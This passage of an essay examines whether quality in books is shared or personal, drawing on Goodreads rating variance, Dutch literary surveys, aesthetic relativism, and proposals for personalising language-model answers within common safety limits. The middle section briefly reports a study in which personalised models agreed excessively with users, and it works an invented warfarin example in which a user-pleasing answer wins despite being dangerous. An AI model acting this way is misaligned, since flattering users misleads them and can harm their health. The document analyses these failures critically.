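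To look for suitable groups, they studied 57,369 reviews of 14,647 titles that Danish newspapers, blogs and other media published between 2010 and 2021. Blogs gave higher grades than newspapers, and men's and women's tastes also seemed to differ. The men's five favourites included Herman Melville, Roberto Bolaño and Victor Hugo, while the women's top-rated books included romances, thrillers and fantasy. John Williams's *Stoner* and Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch* were among the books that did well with both sexes and in both media.

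These figures show that the groups behave differently, but not that members of the same group agree with each other. The groups also overlap. Men were more likely to review male authors in newspapers, while women reviewing women dominated the blogs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of gender from the effects of the medium and the choice of book. The Danish study does not report a more direct test, which would compare how closely two newspaper critics agree about a book with how closely a critic and a blogger do.

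Bizzoni and colleagues also had to guess each reviewer's gender. They used a service that estimates whether a person is male or female from their first name, based on a list of 250,000 names. The service allows for only two genders, and 9,427 reviews, about 16%, remained unclassified. They call the method less than ideal but good enough for a preliminary study. They leave open when a system should adapt to a group's preference and when it should treat that preference as a bias to correct. Even if every guess were right, a system that offered women romances because other women liked them would serve many women badly.

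The division between experts and the public has stronger support. *A Matter of Perspective* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that separates the public's judgments, such as Goodreads ratings and bestseller lists, from experts' judgments, such as awards and university syllabuses. *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization* (Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp, 2025) compares the two for 7,939 novels. The 591 novels classed as canonical, because of prizes, anthologies, syllabuses or a classics series, had more Goodreads ratings than the others, but their average ratings were no higher and their ratings were more divided.

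This may be partly because canonical books reach people who would never have picked them, such as students with a reading list. But novels in more difficult language divided readers even after the researchers allowed for publicity, and an average does not show such divisions.

### What Dutch readers call literary

Readers agree much more about how literary a novel is. Van Dalen-Oskam's *The Riddle of Literary Quality* (2023) reports on a 2013 survey of almost 14,000 Dutch readers. Participants marked which of 401 recent novels they had read and gave a selection of them two scores from 1 to 7, one for how good the book was and one for how literary it was. The researchers left "literary" undefined to find out what readers meant by it.

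The averages still fell into a clear order. Novels that publishers labelled literary fiction scored 5.44 for literary quality, thrillers 3.94 and romances 2.95. Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* came top with 6.6, and *Fifty Shades of Grey* came last with 2.1. Van Dalen-Oskam, Groes and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Perceptions of Literary Quality*, found the same order of genres when they repeated the survey in the United Kingdom.

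Some of this agreement comes from the texts. In the Dutch survey, novels with more complex language tended to get higher literary scores. Van Cranenburgh and Bod (2017) built a model that used only features of the text and explained 61% of the variation in those scores. Each book's score was an average, however, and individual readers could be far from it. Tatiana de Rosnay's *Sarah's Key* averaged 4.7, but one reader called it highly literary for its interwoven storylines and another gave it the lowest possible score for its clichés.

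Reputation also seems to have affected the scores. The survey invited participants to rate books they had not read, and they gave the most literary novels about the same literary scores as actual readers did. The highest-ranked novel by a woman came 32nd. Van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues conclude that Dutch readers were biased against women who wrote literary fiction, though the first British results suggested less bias. Readers did agree about which novels were literary, but convention and prejudice produced part of that agreement.

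### Disagreement without a mistake

Suppose Ann says a novel is delightful and Ben says it isn't. Many people feel that Ann and Ben really disagree and that neither of them is wrong. *Faultless Disagreement* (Max Kölbel, 2004) defines such a case as one where one person judges that p, another judges that not-p, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to rule this out. If the novel is delightful, Ben believes something false, and if it isn't, Ann does. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

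If Ann only means "delightful to me", then neither she nor Ben is mistaken, but they no longer disagree, since Ben can agree that the book delights Ann. Kölbel instead proposed that a claim about taste can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, and that people make a mistake when they believe something that is false from their own perspective. Ann can then accept the same claim that Ben rejects without either being at fault. They can still go wrong in other ways, for instance if Ann calls the book delightful to impress Ben.

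John MacFarlane developed another version of relativism in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). He holds that the truth of a claim about taste depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. This helps explain why people take back old opinions. A child who loves fish sticks calls them tasty. Years later, the same person can't stand them and says, "I was wrong about that", although the child described the pleasure accurately. Readers say similar things about the novels they loved at fourteen. For MacFarlane, Ben is entitled to call Ann's claim false, even though Ann broke no rule in making it.

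Relativism explains how people could disagree about a work without any of them being wrong, but a spread of ratings is not enough to establish that this is happening. If half of a novel's readers like it and half dislike it, a follower of Hume could attribute the split to prejudice, lack of practice or a blameless difference in taste, while a relativist could say that each half is right by its own taste. Wide disagreement is therefore compatible with there being a fact about merit, but it is not evidence for such a fact.

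Agreement among readers would not settle the question either. Nearly everyone likes sugar, perhaps more because of human biology than because of sugar's merit, and the Music Lab participants' choices became more alike partly because they followed one another. Changes in disagreement after further reading and discussion would be more informative. Hume observed that many people who miss a fine passage on their own can enjoy it once somebody points it out. If readers moved closer together as they reread a book and heard what others had noticed in it, without simply deferring to them, that would support the idea that some of them had missed something. If they stayed just as far apart, their difference would more likely be blameless. The Goodreads study has only one rating per reader and book, so it cannot show whether readers' views converge.

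### Enjoyment and merit

The Goodreads study also measured how much readers enjoyed books, which is not what critics claim to judge. Goodreads labels its stars from "did not like it" to "it was amazing", and Rosenbusch and Korthals accordingly present their conclusion as one about how enjoyable books are. A reader can, without contradiction, love a book they consider trash or be bored by one they consider great.

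The Dutch survey shows how much ratings depend on the question asked. Sophie Kinsella's *I've Got Your Number* averaged 5.5 for how good it was and 2.4 for how literary it was. Lee Child's thriller *61 Hours* averaged 5.9 and 3.2. Literary fiction scored about 2.5 points higher than romance on the literary scale, but only about half a point higher on the general quality scale. A researcher with only the general scale would have concluded that readers see little difference between these genres. But the literary scale doesn't measure merit, and a reader who rates Kinsella's novel as good but not literary may not mean the low literary score as a criticism.

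Critics usually support a verdict with reasons, and *Literature, Genre Fiction, and Standards of Criticism* describes several kinds. A murder mystery fails as a mystery if the killer is obvious too early. James Wood faults John Updike's novel *Terrorist* because the thoughts of its teenage hero are in Updike's vocabulary rather than the boy's. Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen value works for how well they develop themes of lasting human concern, such as freedom and mortality. Other readers can check such reasons against the book, which they can't do with a report of pleasure, but they may still weigh the reasons differently. For example, a reader could agree that the boy would never think in those sentences and still consider Updike's prose the reason to read him.

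If merit and enjoyment can differ this much, the low agreement on Goodreads does not refute Hume. He tied merit to the pleasure of good judges, and nobody has selected Goodreads reviewers for delicacy or freedom from prejudice. The experienced reviewers come closest, but a long list of ratings is evidence of little besides practice. The low agreement does count against the simplest version of weak perspectivism, which equates a book's merit with the pleasure it gives the average reader.

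The distinction affects which target suits a given purpose. Someone choosing a book for a train journey mostly wants to know what they will enjoy, so the advice to ignore strangers' ratings may be sound even if Robson is right that centuries of praise are evidence of excellence. A prize jury or a teacher choosing set texts has to judge merit, and neither a perfect forecast of every reader's star rating nor a perfect average of those ratings would show which works have it.

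## The case for personal scores within common limits

A third position is that the target should depend on the subject. A system should aim at what the user will enjoy in matters of taste, such as choosing a novel, but apply the same standard for every user when truth or harm is at issue, as with a question about a medicine. People who hold this position can accept everything Rosenbusch and Korthals concluded about the enjoyment of books and still want one standard for medical advice.

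Common standards are needed because a personal score misses certain failures. A user may love a false answer and never learn that it was false. The harm may also fall on someone else. A man who asks for a convincing letter accusing his neighbour of theft might give the result top marks, and the neighbour's view would not affect his score.

### A rule and a weighted sum

The position amounts to a rule: among the outputs that pass shared tests of accuracy and safety, choose the one with the highest personal score. Let p_u(y) be the personal score of output y for user u, and let A(y) and S(y) be its accuracy and safety, which do not depend on the user. With pass marks a and s, the system should

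choose y to maximize p_u(y), subject to A(y) ≥ a and S(y) ≥ s

Nearly every published novel passes both tests, so for novels the rule leads to the same recommendations as extreme perspectivism. When a question has one correct answer, the accuracy test removes most candidates, and the reader's taste affects only how the answer is worded.

A developer could instead weight the scores and add them together, as X does with its forecasts of replies, reposts and likes. An invented example shows the difference. A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with warfarin. The system scores three candidate answers from 0 to 10, and the pass mark for accuracy is 7.

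| Answer | Personal score | Accuracy | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, go ahead" | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.6 | No |
| Short warning | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Technical lecture | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 8.8 | Yes |

With weights of 0.7 on the personal score and 0.3 on accuracy, the dangerous answer scores highest, because its three extra points for pleasing the user add 2.1 and its lower accuracy subtracts only 1.8. With a much heavier weight on accuracy, the lecture scores highest instead, even though the short warning is accurate enough and the user would rather read it. With equal weights, the short warning scores highest here, at 7.5, but an answer with a personal score of 10 and a failing accuracy of 6 would beat it with 8. Under the rule, the short warning ranks first in every case, because no personal score can make up for a failed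 test.

Pass marks also have drawbacks. An answer that scores just below the mark fails however much the user would have liked it, and an error in measuring accuracy can pass an inaccurate answer or fail one that is accurate enough. A long search can also exploit flaws in a test, as it can with a reward model. People also trade small amounts of accuracy for pleasure, as when they choose a lively popular history over a more careful textbook. A weighted sum is a reasonable way to handle such trades, and pass marks should be kept for failures that no amount of pleasure should excuse.

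### Gains and costs of personal answers

There is little reason to accept this extra machinery unless personal scores improve noticeably on common ones. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a sizeable gain in style. The researchers turned the strongest style tastes of each of 100 simulated users, such as a liking for tables or concise answers, into at most four plain instructions to a model. The resulting responses beat ordinary ones 68% of the time when judged by that user's tastes, but only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's, so a single quality score would have shown no improvement.

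The same experiment compared two ways of choosing among ten models. Choosing by prompt alone beat a baseline 52% of the time, and choosing by both user and prompt beat it 65% of the time. These win rates are based on the predicted preferences of simulated users, and real people may be less consistent.

Personal information can also make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving 13 models user profiles and stored memories made them more likely to agree excessively with the user, offer a narrower range of responses, and bring up irrelevant personal details. Supporters of the third position want to keep the gains in style and use common limits to contain problems like these.

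### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed a version of the position for language models. It divides the decisions among three tiers:

- **Tier One** covers outputs that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. The company that supplies the model must block them.
- **Tier Two** covers restrictions and requirements that this company, or another company building an application on the model, chooses to add. One might require the model to present several views on whether cannabis should be legal.
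- **Tier Three** covers what the individual user wants.

No tier can override the one above it. A user could have a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not one that explains how to make a bomb if the supplier has ruled that out. The proposal also covers requests that no acceptable output would satisfy, which the bare rule does not address. Kirk and colleagues would have the model refuse most requests that break a Tier One restriction, but they suggest that a warning, educational material or an offer of support may be enough for Tier Two.

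Under this proposal, users would have more control over some features of an answer than others. They could choose any tone and style, since these create few risks. Political views could vary too, but perhaps only within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) defends a similar combination. She objects that training on pooled preferences fits a model to an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. She accepts that personal models could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their present values or manipulate them, but considers these dangers manageable if safety constraints stay the same for everybody while other preferences vary.

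### Three forms of pluralism

A personal answer is only one way to serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguished three forms of pluralism in AI models, and later researchers have kept the terms. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable, a model gives all the reasonable answers, possibly in one response. Under steerable pluralism, a model answers from a particular perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some target population would.

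*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as steerable pluralism, because the developer steers the model towards one user's values. The difference from distributional pluralism matters when a system must make a single recommendation. Suppose 70% of people prefer a beach holiday and 30% prefer the mountains. A system that always recommends the beach suits 70% of them. A distributional system recommends the beach 70% of the time, whoever is asking, and suits 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system personalised to each person's preference suits everyone.

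Distributional pluralism is more useful for imitating a population, and researchers test it against opinion surveys. But on a factual question, a distributional model would repeat a popular misconception in proportion to the share of people who believe it.

Overton pluralism suits disputes that the user wants to understand. Kirk and colleagues' cannabis requirement is a modest example. One earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover several perspectives. Khurana and colleagues warn that a response listing every perspective can overload its reader. Someone also has to decide which perspectives are reasonable enough to include, so this form of pluralism already includes a common limit.

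### Google's two rating scales

Google's search engine uses separate standards for quality and usefulness. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 contractors score its search results. Their manual, *General Guidelines* (September 2025), was still current in October 2026 and has two main scales.

Page Quality runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, and does not depend on what anyone searched for. Raters first check whether the page has a harmful or deceptive purpose, then whether it could cause harm, is untrustworthy or is spam. A page that fails any check is rated Lowest. Otherwise the rating reflects how well the page achieves its own purpose, so a humour page can rate as highly as an encyclopedia entry. Raters consider the page's effort, originality, skill and accuracy, and its creator's experience, expertise and authority,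 but above all whether the page deserves trust.

Google's Needs Met rating measures how well a result serves the person searching, from Fails to Meet through Slightly, Moderately and Highly Meets to Fully Meets. Google reserves the top rating for searches with one specific target, such as a named website or a simple fact. No page can fully meet the search "knitting", because some people want patterns and others want videos.

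The two scales can diverge because a good page can be useless for a particular query. A good page about pianos gets a respectable Page Quality rating, but the result fails to meet the need if the search engine uses the piano's octave count to answer a question about guitars. Usefulness can't make up for poor quality either. An untrustworthy or inaccurate page is not eligible for Highly Meets, and a scam or a page of gibberish normally gets Fails to Meet. In one of Google's examples, an article about the symptoms of dehydration is exactly on topic but counts as unhelpful because nothing suggests that its author has medical expertise.

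Google sets a stricter standard for topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life". These are topics that could significantly affect people's health, safety or finances, or the welfare of society. Pages on such topics have to be accurate and agree with well-established expert consensus. Google treats the category as a spectrum and illustrates it with examples like these:

| | Clearly in the category | Possibly | Unlikely |
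|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tsunami evacuation routes | Weather forecast | Winners of music awards |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Opinion | Why a racial group is inferior | Why an exercise is inferior | Why a rock band is inferior |

Google suggests asking whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm or whether most people would be happy just to ask their friends. The row of opinions shows that the test concerns consequences as well as facts, because people have used the first of the three opinions to justify violence.

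The system differs from the rule in two ways. First, Needs Met is not a personal score, since Google tells raters to set aside their own preferences and represent the people of their language and region, which is closer to mild perspectivism. Second, users can lift some of the limits by asking clearly enough, which Kirk and colleagues' top tier does not allow. If someone searches for a particular website, that site fully meets the need even if its quality is very low, and a medical result may depart from the consensus if the person is plainly looking for an alternative view.

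The limits also apply to individual results, not to the search engine as a whole. No single rating changes a page's ranking. In testimony cited by Rijo, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, said that Google combines the ratings for many searches into one measure of "information satisfaction", from 0 to 100. He estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. Such a score can rise while the results for some searches get worse. A developer who wants firm limits therefore has to check for failures separately, even if raters judge every result by strict standards.

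### Deciding what counts as taste

Anyone who applies the rule has to decide which outputs are matters of taste. Khurana and colleagues similarly argue that language systems dealing with disagreement should first recognise whether an input needs subjective treatment. The answer can vary within a topic. People often disagree about whether a comment is offensive, but they tend to agree about severe hate speech, so a single pooled judgement is enough there.

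They also distinguish disagreement from missing information. Everyone understands the sentence "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether it is hate speech. A comment containing a slur is harder to interpret if nobody knows who wrote it, because members of the targeted group sometimes reclaim such words. In that case, a system needs more context before anyone's preferences are relevant.

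Under Google's rough test for questions of fact, raters can treat a question as simple if most people would agree on the correct answer and it fits into a sentence or two or a short list. The price of Starbucks stock meets this test, unlike the question of whether to invest in Starbucks. Investment advice has no single right answer, but it isn't just a matter of taste, because bad advice can ruin people. A system that sorted every question into fact or taste would therefore handle investment questions badly.

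Defenders of the position can reply that every other design also decides what to treat as a matter of taste, but less openly. A developer treats everything as taste by ranking only on personal scores, and nothing as taste by ranking only on one common score. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only the third position has this problem, but it doesn't help with the hard cases.

### Answers that mix taste and fact

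Most useful answers contain both matters of taste and claims that should be judged by a common standard. A reply about warfarin, for example, has a tone and a length as well as a medical claim. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask which aspects of a model's behaviour should be personal, and how far each may vary, instead of classifying whole answers as personal or common. The warfarin reply's tone would then depend on the user's taste, but its medical claim would still have to meet the common standard.

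The parts are not always independent. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) found that a preference for short answers can make a model skip steps it needs on a hard question and get the answer wrong. The problem is partly one of engineering, because separating the work of answering from the work of adapting the answer to the user raised robustness by 20% on average in the study. Robustness here means how well a model keeps its facts right when it knows the user's preferences.

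Separation works less well when taste affects which facts to include. Suppose an investor who dislikes bad news asks for a summary of a company's accounts. Every sentence in the summary could be true even if it left out the debts, so the common test has to cover omissions as well as errors, much as the cannabis requirement does for opinions. But the more the test requires, the less room it leaves for the user's preferences.

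### Whose limits

The limits may also impose the values of the people who set them on everyone else. Kirk and colleagues concede that setting limits involves subjective and contentious choices, but reply mainly that models already carry the values of a few people. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the human feedback, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and regard it as unplanned personalisation, in which everyone gets a model fitted to the tastes of a few workers. Users and critics can at least read and dispute limits that are explicit.

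The reply does not show that any particular set of limits is right. Beyond content that existing law forbids, Kirk and colleagues offer no principle for deciding what belongs in each tier. Relying on law is also awkward, because in a country that bans criticism of its rulers, the top tier would require every model to refuse requests for such criticism. Gârbacea's universal safety constraints require some agreement about harm, but people who rate the safety of AI outputs often disagree about it.

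A company can even change where it chooses to be strict. Google redefined its "Your Money or Your Life" topics in 2022, and Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* covers another change to the definitions in 2025. Such revisions can correct mistakes, but they also show how much depends on whoever writes the manual. That power is incomplete, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, anyone with enough skill and computing power could take an openly released model and build a personalised system without the limits.

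## What shares of rating variance show about quality

People who want personal scores for novels, whether or not they also want common limits on other outputs, rely on the same two figures from the Goodreads data. Readers accounted for 30.28% of the variance in star ratings, and books for 3.53%. Rosenbusch and Korthals inferred extreme perspectivism from these shares, but the inference is less direct than it looks. The readers' share has no bearing on which book anyone should pick, and most of the variance that does bear on that choice is in neither share.

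### Leniency and the choice of a book

The 30.28% is variance in leniency, which cancels whenever one person compares two books. If some Goodreads users became stricter and others more generous, doubling the variance in leniency, the readers' share would rise to 46%, the books' share would fall to 2.7%, and the ratio between them would double to about 17. But every user would still put the same books in the same order, so the ratio can't measure how personal taste is.

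An extreme perspectivist could reply that leniency is a kind of taste. Hönekopp (2006) considers this possibility in *Once More*, a study of how people judge faces. In his example, Jessica rates three faces 1, 2 and 3, while the average judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. She may just use the low end of the scale, or she may like all three faces less. To find out which is more common, Hönekopp timed how long 100 students looked at 54 faces while rating them. Students looked longer at attractive faces. Those who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, so some leniency reflects real liking.

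*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed twins' ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces. People differed reliably in the average rating they gave, and genetic differences explained roughly a quarter to two-fifths of that variation.

A generous Goodreads user may truly enjoy reading more than a harsh one. That would help a publisher guess who will buy books, but not which book to offer each of them. Even if the entire 30% share of rating variance reflects real enjoyment, it doesn't support personal rankings.

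Without leniency, the books' share becomes

3.53 / (3.53 + 66.19) ≈ 5.1%

where 66.19 is the remainder that neither books nor readers explain. The same calculation for the subsamples gives a rather different picture from the original ratios.

| Sample | Readers ÷ books | Books' share without leniency |
|---|---|---|
| All star ratings | 8.6 | 5.1% |
| Written fiction only | 9.2 | 4.6% |
| The half of books with the fewest ratings | 12.6 | 5.5% |
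| Without users who rate everything the same | 5.4 | 5.6% |
| Readers within a genre they like | 5.9 | 5.0% |
| Experienced reviewers | 2.4 | 9.4% |

In the first five rows the ratio ranges from 5.4 to 12.6, mostly because of leniency, while the share of variance that can rank books hardly changes. That stable share supports Rosenbusch and Korthals's case against mild perspectivism, because fans of a genre agree with one another no better than the general public does. The experienced reviewers are the exception, with nearly twice the usual share.

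### Rating everything twice

The remaining 66.19% of the variance mixes private taste with noise. A single rating isn't enough to tell whether an extra star reflects a settled preference or a good mood.

Low agreement between people does not answer the question either, because it can occur without any stable private taste. Hönekopp imagined an experiment in which two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each judge's own ratings, repeated later, also correlate at 0.40. These people would agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, so everything stable in their ratings would be shared.

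His solution was to have every judge rate every face twice, a week apart. If a judge departs from the average in the same way both times, that is private taste, and if the departure disappears, it was noise. From the variances of the separate parts he calculated two "beholder indices", named after the proverb about beauty:

bi₁ = V(private) / [V(private) + V(shared)]

bi₂ = [V(private) + V(leniency)] / [V(private) + V(leniency) + V(shared)]

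Hönekopp's two indices, bi₁ and bi₂, both exclude noise. They run from 0, where all stable taste is shared, to 1, where all of it is personal. The index bi₁ excludes a rater's leniency as a meaningless habit of scale use, while bi₂ counts it as personal taste. In Hönekopp's three experiments, bi₁ was between 0.44 and 0.56 and bi₂ between 0.57 and 0.65, so personal and shared taste in faces were about equally strong.

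Taste in art is more personal. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces from 1 to 7, and repeat the ratings a week later. The researchers asked about half of the women to follow their own taste. Their ratings split as follows, leaving out very small session effects.

| Part of the variance | Abstract artworks | Faces |
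|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| **bi₁** | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| **bi₂** | 0.79 | 0.44 |

With only one session, Leder and colleagues could not have separated private taste from noise, and about 69% of the variance in the artwork ratings would have been unexplained, close to the 66% in the Goodreads data. The second session showed that about two-thirds of that unexplained share was private taste.

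The other women had to guess what people in general would like. Their bi₁ was 0.68 for artworks and 0.27 for faces, not much lower than the first group's. Google similarly tells its search raters to set their own preferences aside, and this result suggests that their scores may still reflect a good deal of private taste. But the researchers could not test whether the differences between the indices were larger than chance would produce.

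### Private taste in the Goodreads ratings

The Goodreads ratings are compatible with private taste accounting for anything from none to all of the 66.19%, so bi₁ could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.95 (66.19/69.72). At the bottom of that range, readers would all share the same underlying ranking of books, and their ratings would differ only through leniency and noise. At the top, nearly all stable taste would be personal. bi₂ has a much narrower range, from 0.90 to 0.96, but only because it counts leniency as taste.

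I would not put much weight on the bottom of the range, a defender of personal scores might say, and would be right. A shortcut shows why:

bi₁ ≈ 1 − (agreement between two people) / (agreement of one person with themselves)

For the abstract artworks, two women's ratings correlated at about 0.20 and one woman's two sets of ratings at 0.71. These correlations give a bi₁ of 0.72, close to the proper figure of 0.74. Two Goodreads readers' ratings correlate at 0.05 after leniency is removed. If readers are as consistent about books as those women were about art, bi₁ is about 0.93. If their consistency is only 0.30, bi₁ is still 0.83. Shared taste would equal private taste only if a reader's repeated ratings of the same books correlated at 0.10. Even for jokes, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.49 in the 2023 study where Rosenbusch and Visser trained models to predict funniness ratings.

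Private taste is probably several times stronger than shared taste among the books and readers in the Goodreads study. That favours the extreme perspectivist, but the study didn't have readers rate the same book twice, so the estimate relies on how consistently people rated pictures and jokes.

### The value of many strangers

A small share of variance can still be useful to someone choosing from a very large stock. The relevant figure is the correlation between a book's true average, the one it would have with unlimited ratings, and one reader's leniency-corrected rating. It is the square root of the books' share:

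√0.0506 ≈ 0.225

This agreement is low even for art. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recalculated how closely each viewer's ratings in an earlier study by Vessel and colleagues matched the average of the other viewers' ratings. The correlations were 0.31 for artworks, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.85 for faces.

How many ratings does it take to get near the true average? With n leniency-corrected ratings per book, the reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average from another group of the same size, is

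n / (n + 66.19/3.53) = n / (n + 18.75)

Averaging about 75 ratings gives a reliability of 0.8, or about 110 if differences in raters' leniency are not removed. In a similar example from Hönekopp, 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 produce averages with a reliability of 0.90. Face researchers had seen such high reliabilities and wrongly concluded that people largely agree. It is also a mistake to conclude from low agreement between individuals that their average must be unstable.

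Rosenbusch and Korthals found in a simulation that averages of readers' scores stayed unreliable, but their dataset has only about 11 ratings per book, which gives a reliability of 0.37. Goodreads itself has many more ratings per book. The 7,939 novels that Bizzoni and colleagues studied averaged 13,174 ratings each, though a few very popular books raise that figure. Sampling error in the average score is negligible for a novel with that many ratings.

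If enjoyment and book averages both follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of books by any score average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on that score. A new reader's expected gain from one of these books over a book picked at random is then 2.67 times the correlation between the score and the reader's rating, in standard deviations of leniency-corrected ratings.

| Ratings averaged per book | Reliability | Correlation with a new reader's rating | Gain from the top 1% |
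|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.225 | 0.60 |

A gain of 0.6 standard deviations means the reader would prefer the top-rated book to a random one about two times in three. This figure is rough because real star ratings bunch near the top of the scale. It applies to a reader who resembles the people who rated the book.

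The advice to place no value on a stranger's opinion is therefore nearly right for one stranger, since even a book from the top 1% of that person's list is only slightly more promising than a random one. But the advice is wrong for thousands of strangers, because their average rating is easy to consult and improves a reader's odds of finding a book they will like. It does so even though, as Rosenbusch and Korthals would point out, it fails to explain about 95% of the variance that remains after removing differences in leniency. A recommender that discarded general ratings would lose that benefit unless its personal scores already included it.

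### Books that reach readers and readers who choose them

All these figures describe books that a publisher accepted and readers then chose. Both kinds of selection can make books look more alike than they are.

Hönekopp reanalysed his data to show how the choice of faces affects bi₁, private taste's share of the combined variance of private and shared taste. He separated faces with middling average ratings from those with very high or very low ones. bi₁ rose to 0.84 among the middling faces and fell to 0.35 among the extreme ones. The variance of private taste was similar in both groups, at 0.64 and 0.68, while the variance of shared taste was 0.13 among the middling faces and 1.26 among the extreme ones. He compares the middling group to a study with only two faces, Leonardo DiCaprio's and George Clooney's. Both would get high average ratings, and any remaining disagreement would be about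 which of the two a person prefers.

Publishers also narrow the range of shared appeal by rejecting manuscripts at the low end. In the extreme case, they would judge shared appeal perfectly and accept only the best tenth of manuscripts. If shared appeal were normally distributed, its variance among the accepted books would then be about 17% of its variance among the submissions. Shared appeal accounts for about 5% of the rating variance on Goodreads, excluding differences in rater leniency. If private taste and noise stayed the same, it would have accounted for about 24% before this selection. Real publishers judge far less accurately, so the true effect should be smaller.

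Narrowing the range of items can also shrink the contribution of private taste. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, found that both shared and personal contributions to people's impressions shrank when the voices they heard varied less. It therefore matters that Rosenbusch and Korthals restrict their advice to professionally published books, because a common score that barely separates published novels might still sort submissions well.

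Selection by readers is harder to see, because a website has no ratings from people who looked at a book and decided not to read it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) measured something similar for songs in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. In 2006 they asked users of Yahoo! Music's radio service to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They then compared these ratings with those the same 5,400 people had given to songs from that set in ordinary use.

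Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs because of which songs people normally heard and chose to rate. About 94% said they very often rated a song they loved, compared with 37% for a song they felt neutral about. People apparently did not become harsher in the survey. In about 1,700 cases across the full group of participants, someone had rated the same song both in the survey and in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well.

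Marlin and colleagues do not report how much of the variance came from the songs in each set, so we can't tell from their experiment how much self-selection shrinks the differences between books. To illustrate how it could, imagine two novels that would average 3.5 and 2.5 on an open-ended scale of enjoyment if everybody read them, with private taste spreading readers around each average by a standard deviation of 1. If people read a novel only when they would enjoy it at 4 or above, and they predict this perfectly, the averages become 4.64 and 4.44. The gap falls from 1 point to 0.2, and with equal numbers of ratings for each novel, the books' share of the variance falls from 20% to about 5%. This matches the Goodreads figure only by coincidence.

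Literary prizes change who reads a book without changing its text, so they provide a natural test of whether ratings depend on the audience. Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 books that had won or been shortlisted for prestigious awards (Social Science Space, 2014). According to a summary in Dawn, the winners' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a point in the two years after a big win, while those of the runners-up did not change. A prize attracts people who would not normally read that sort of book. Sharkey told Chicago Booth, her university's business school, that the negative effect vanished once the researchers accounted for readers' changing tastes and the rise in popularity. A book's average rating therefore depends on its audience as well as on the book.

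Self-selection also makes leniency hard to distinguish from private taste. A reader who is good at picking books they will love gives high ratings throughout, and the Goodreads model counts this as leniency. Some of the 30% may therefore be private taste, which would support the extreme perspectivist. Restricting the sample to fans of a genre, as Rosenbusch and Korthals did, can't correct for self-selection, because it keeps the readers who were already choosing what they like.

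### Books that divide people

The variance shares also treat disagreement as equally strong for every book. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, show how misleading this can be with two sets of four images. The first set has a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef, and the second has a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house. Each of the eight images had an average rating between 3.5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the standard deviation of the first set's ratings was about 1.5 times as large as the second set's, so the variance was about 2.25 times as large. Most images in the first set had one cluster of low ratings and another of high ones, while people mostly rated the bookshop and the farm near the middle.

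The farm image's average rating of 3.7 predicts fairly well how a new viewer will rate it. For the bull terrier image, hardly anyone's rating is close to the average. Pombo and colleagues chose these images because they were extreme, so the sets show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

People are also bad at judging how much their own ratings vary. When new participants estimated the average of their ratings for each set, their estimates correlated with the actual averages at 0.74 and 0.64, but their estimates of the variation were no better than guesses. A reader who thinks a set of books suits them about equally may still strongly like some and strongly dislike others.

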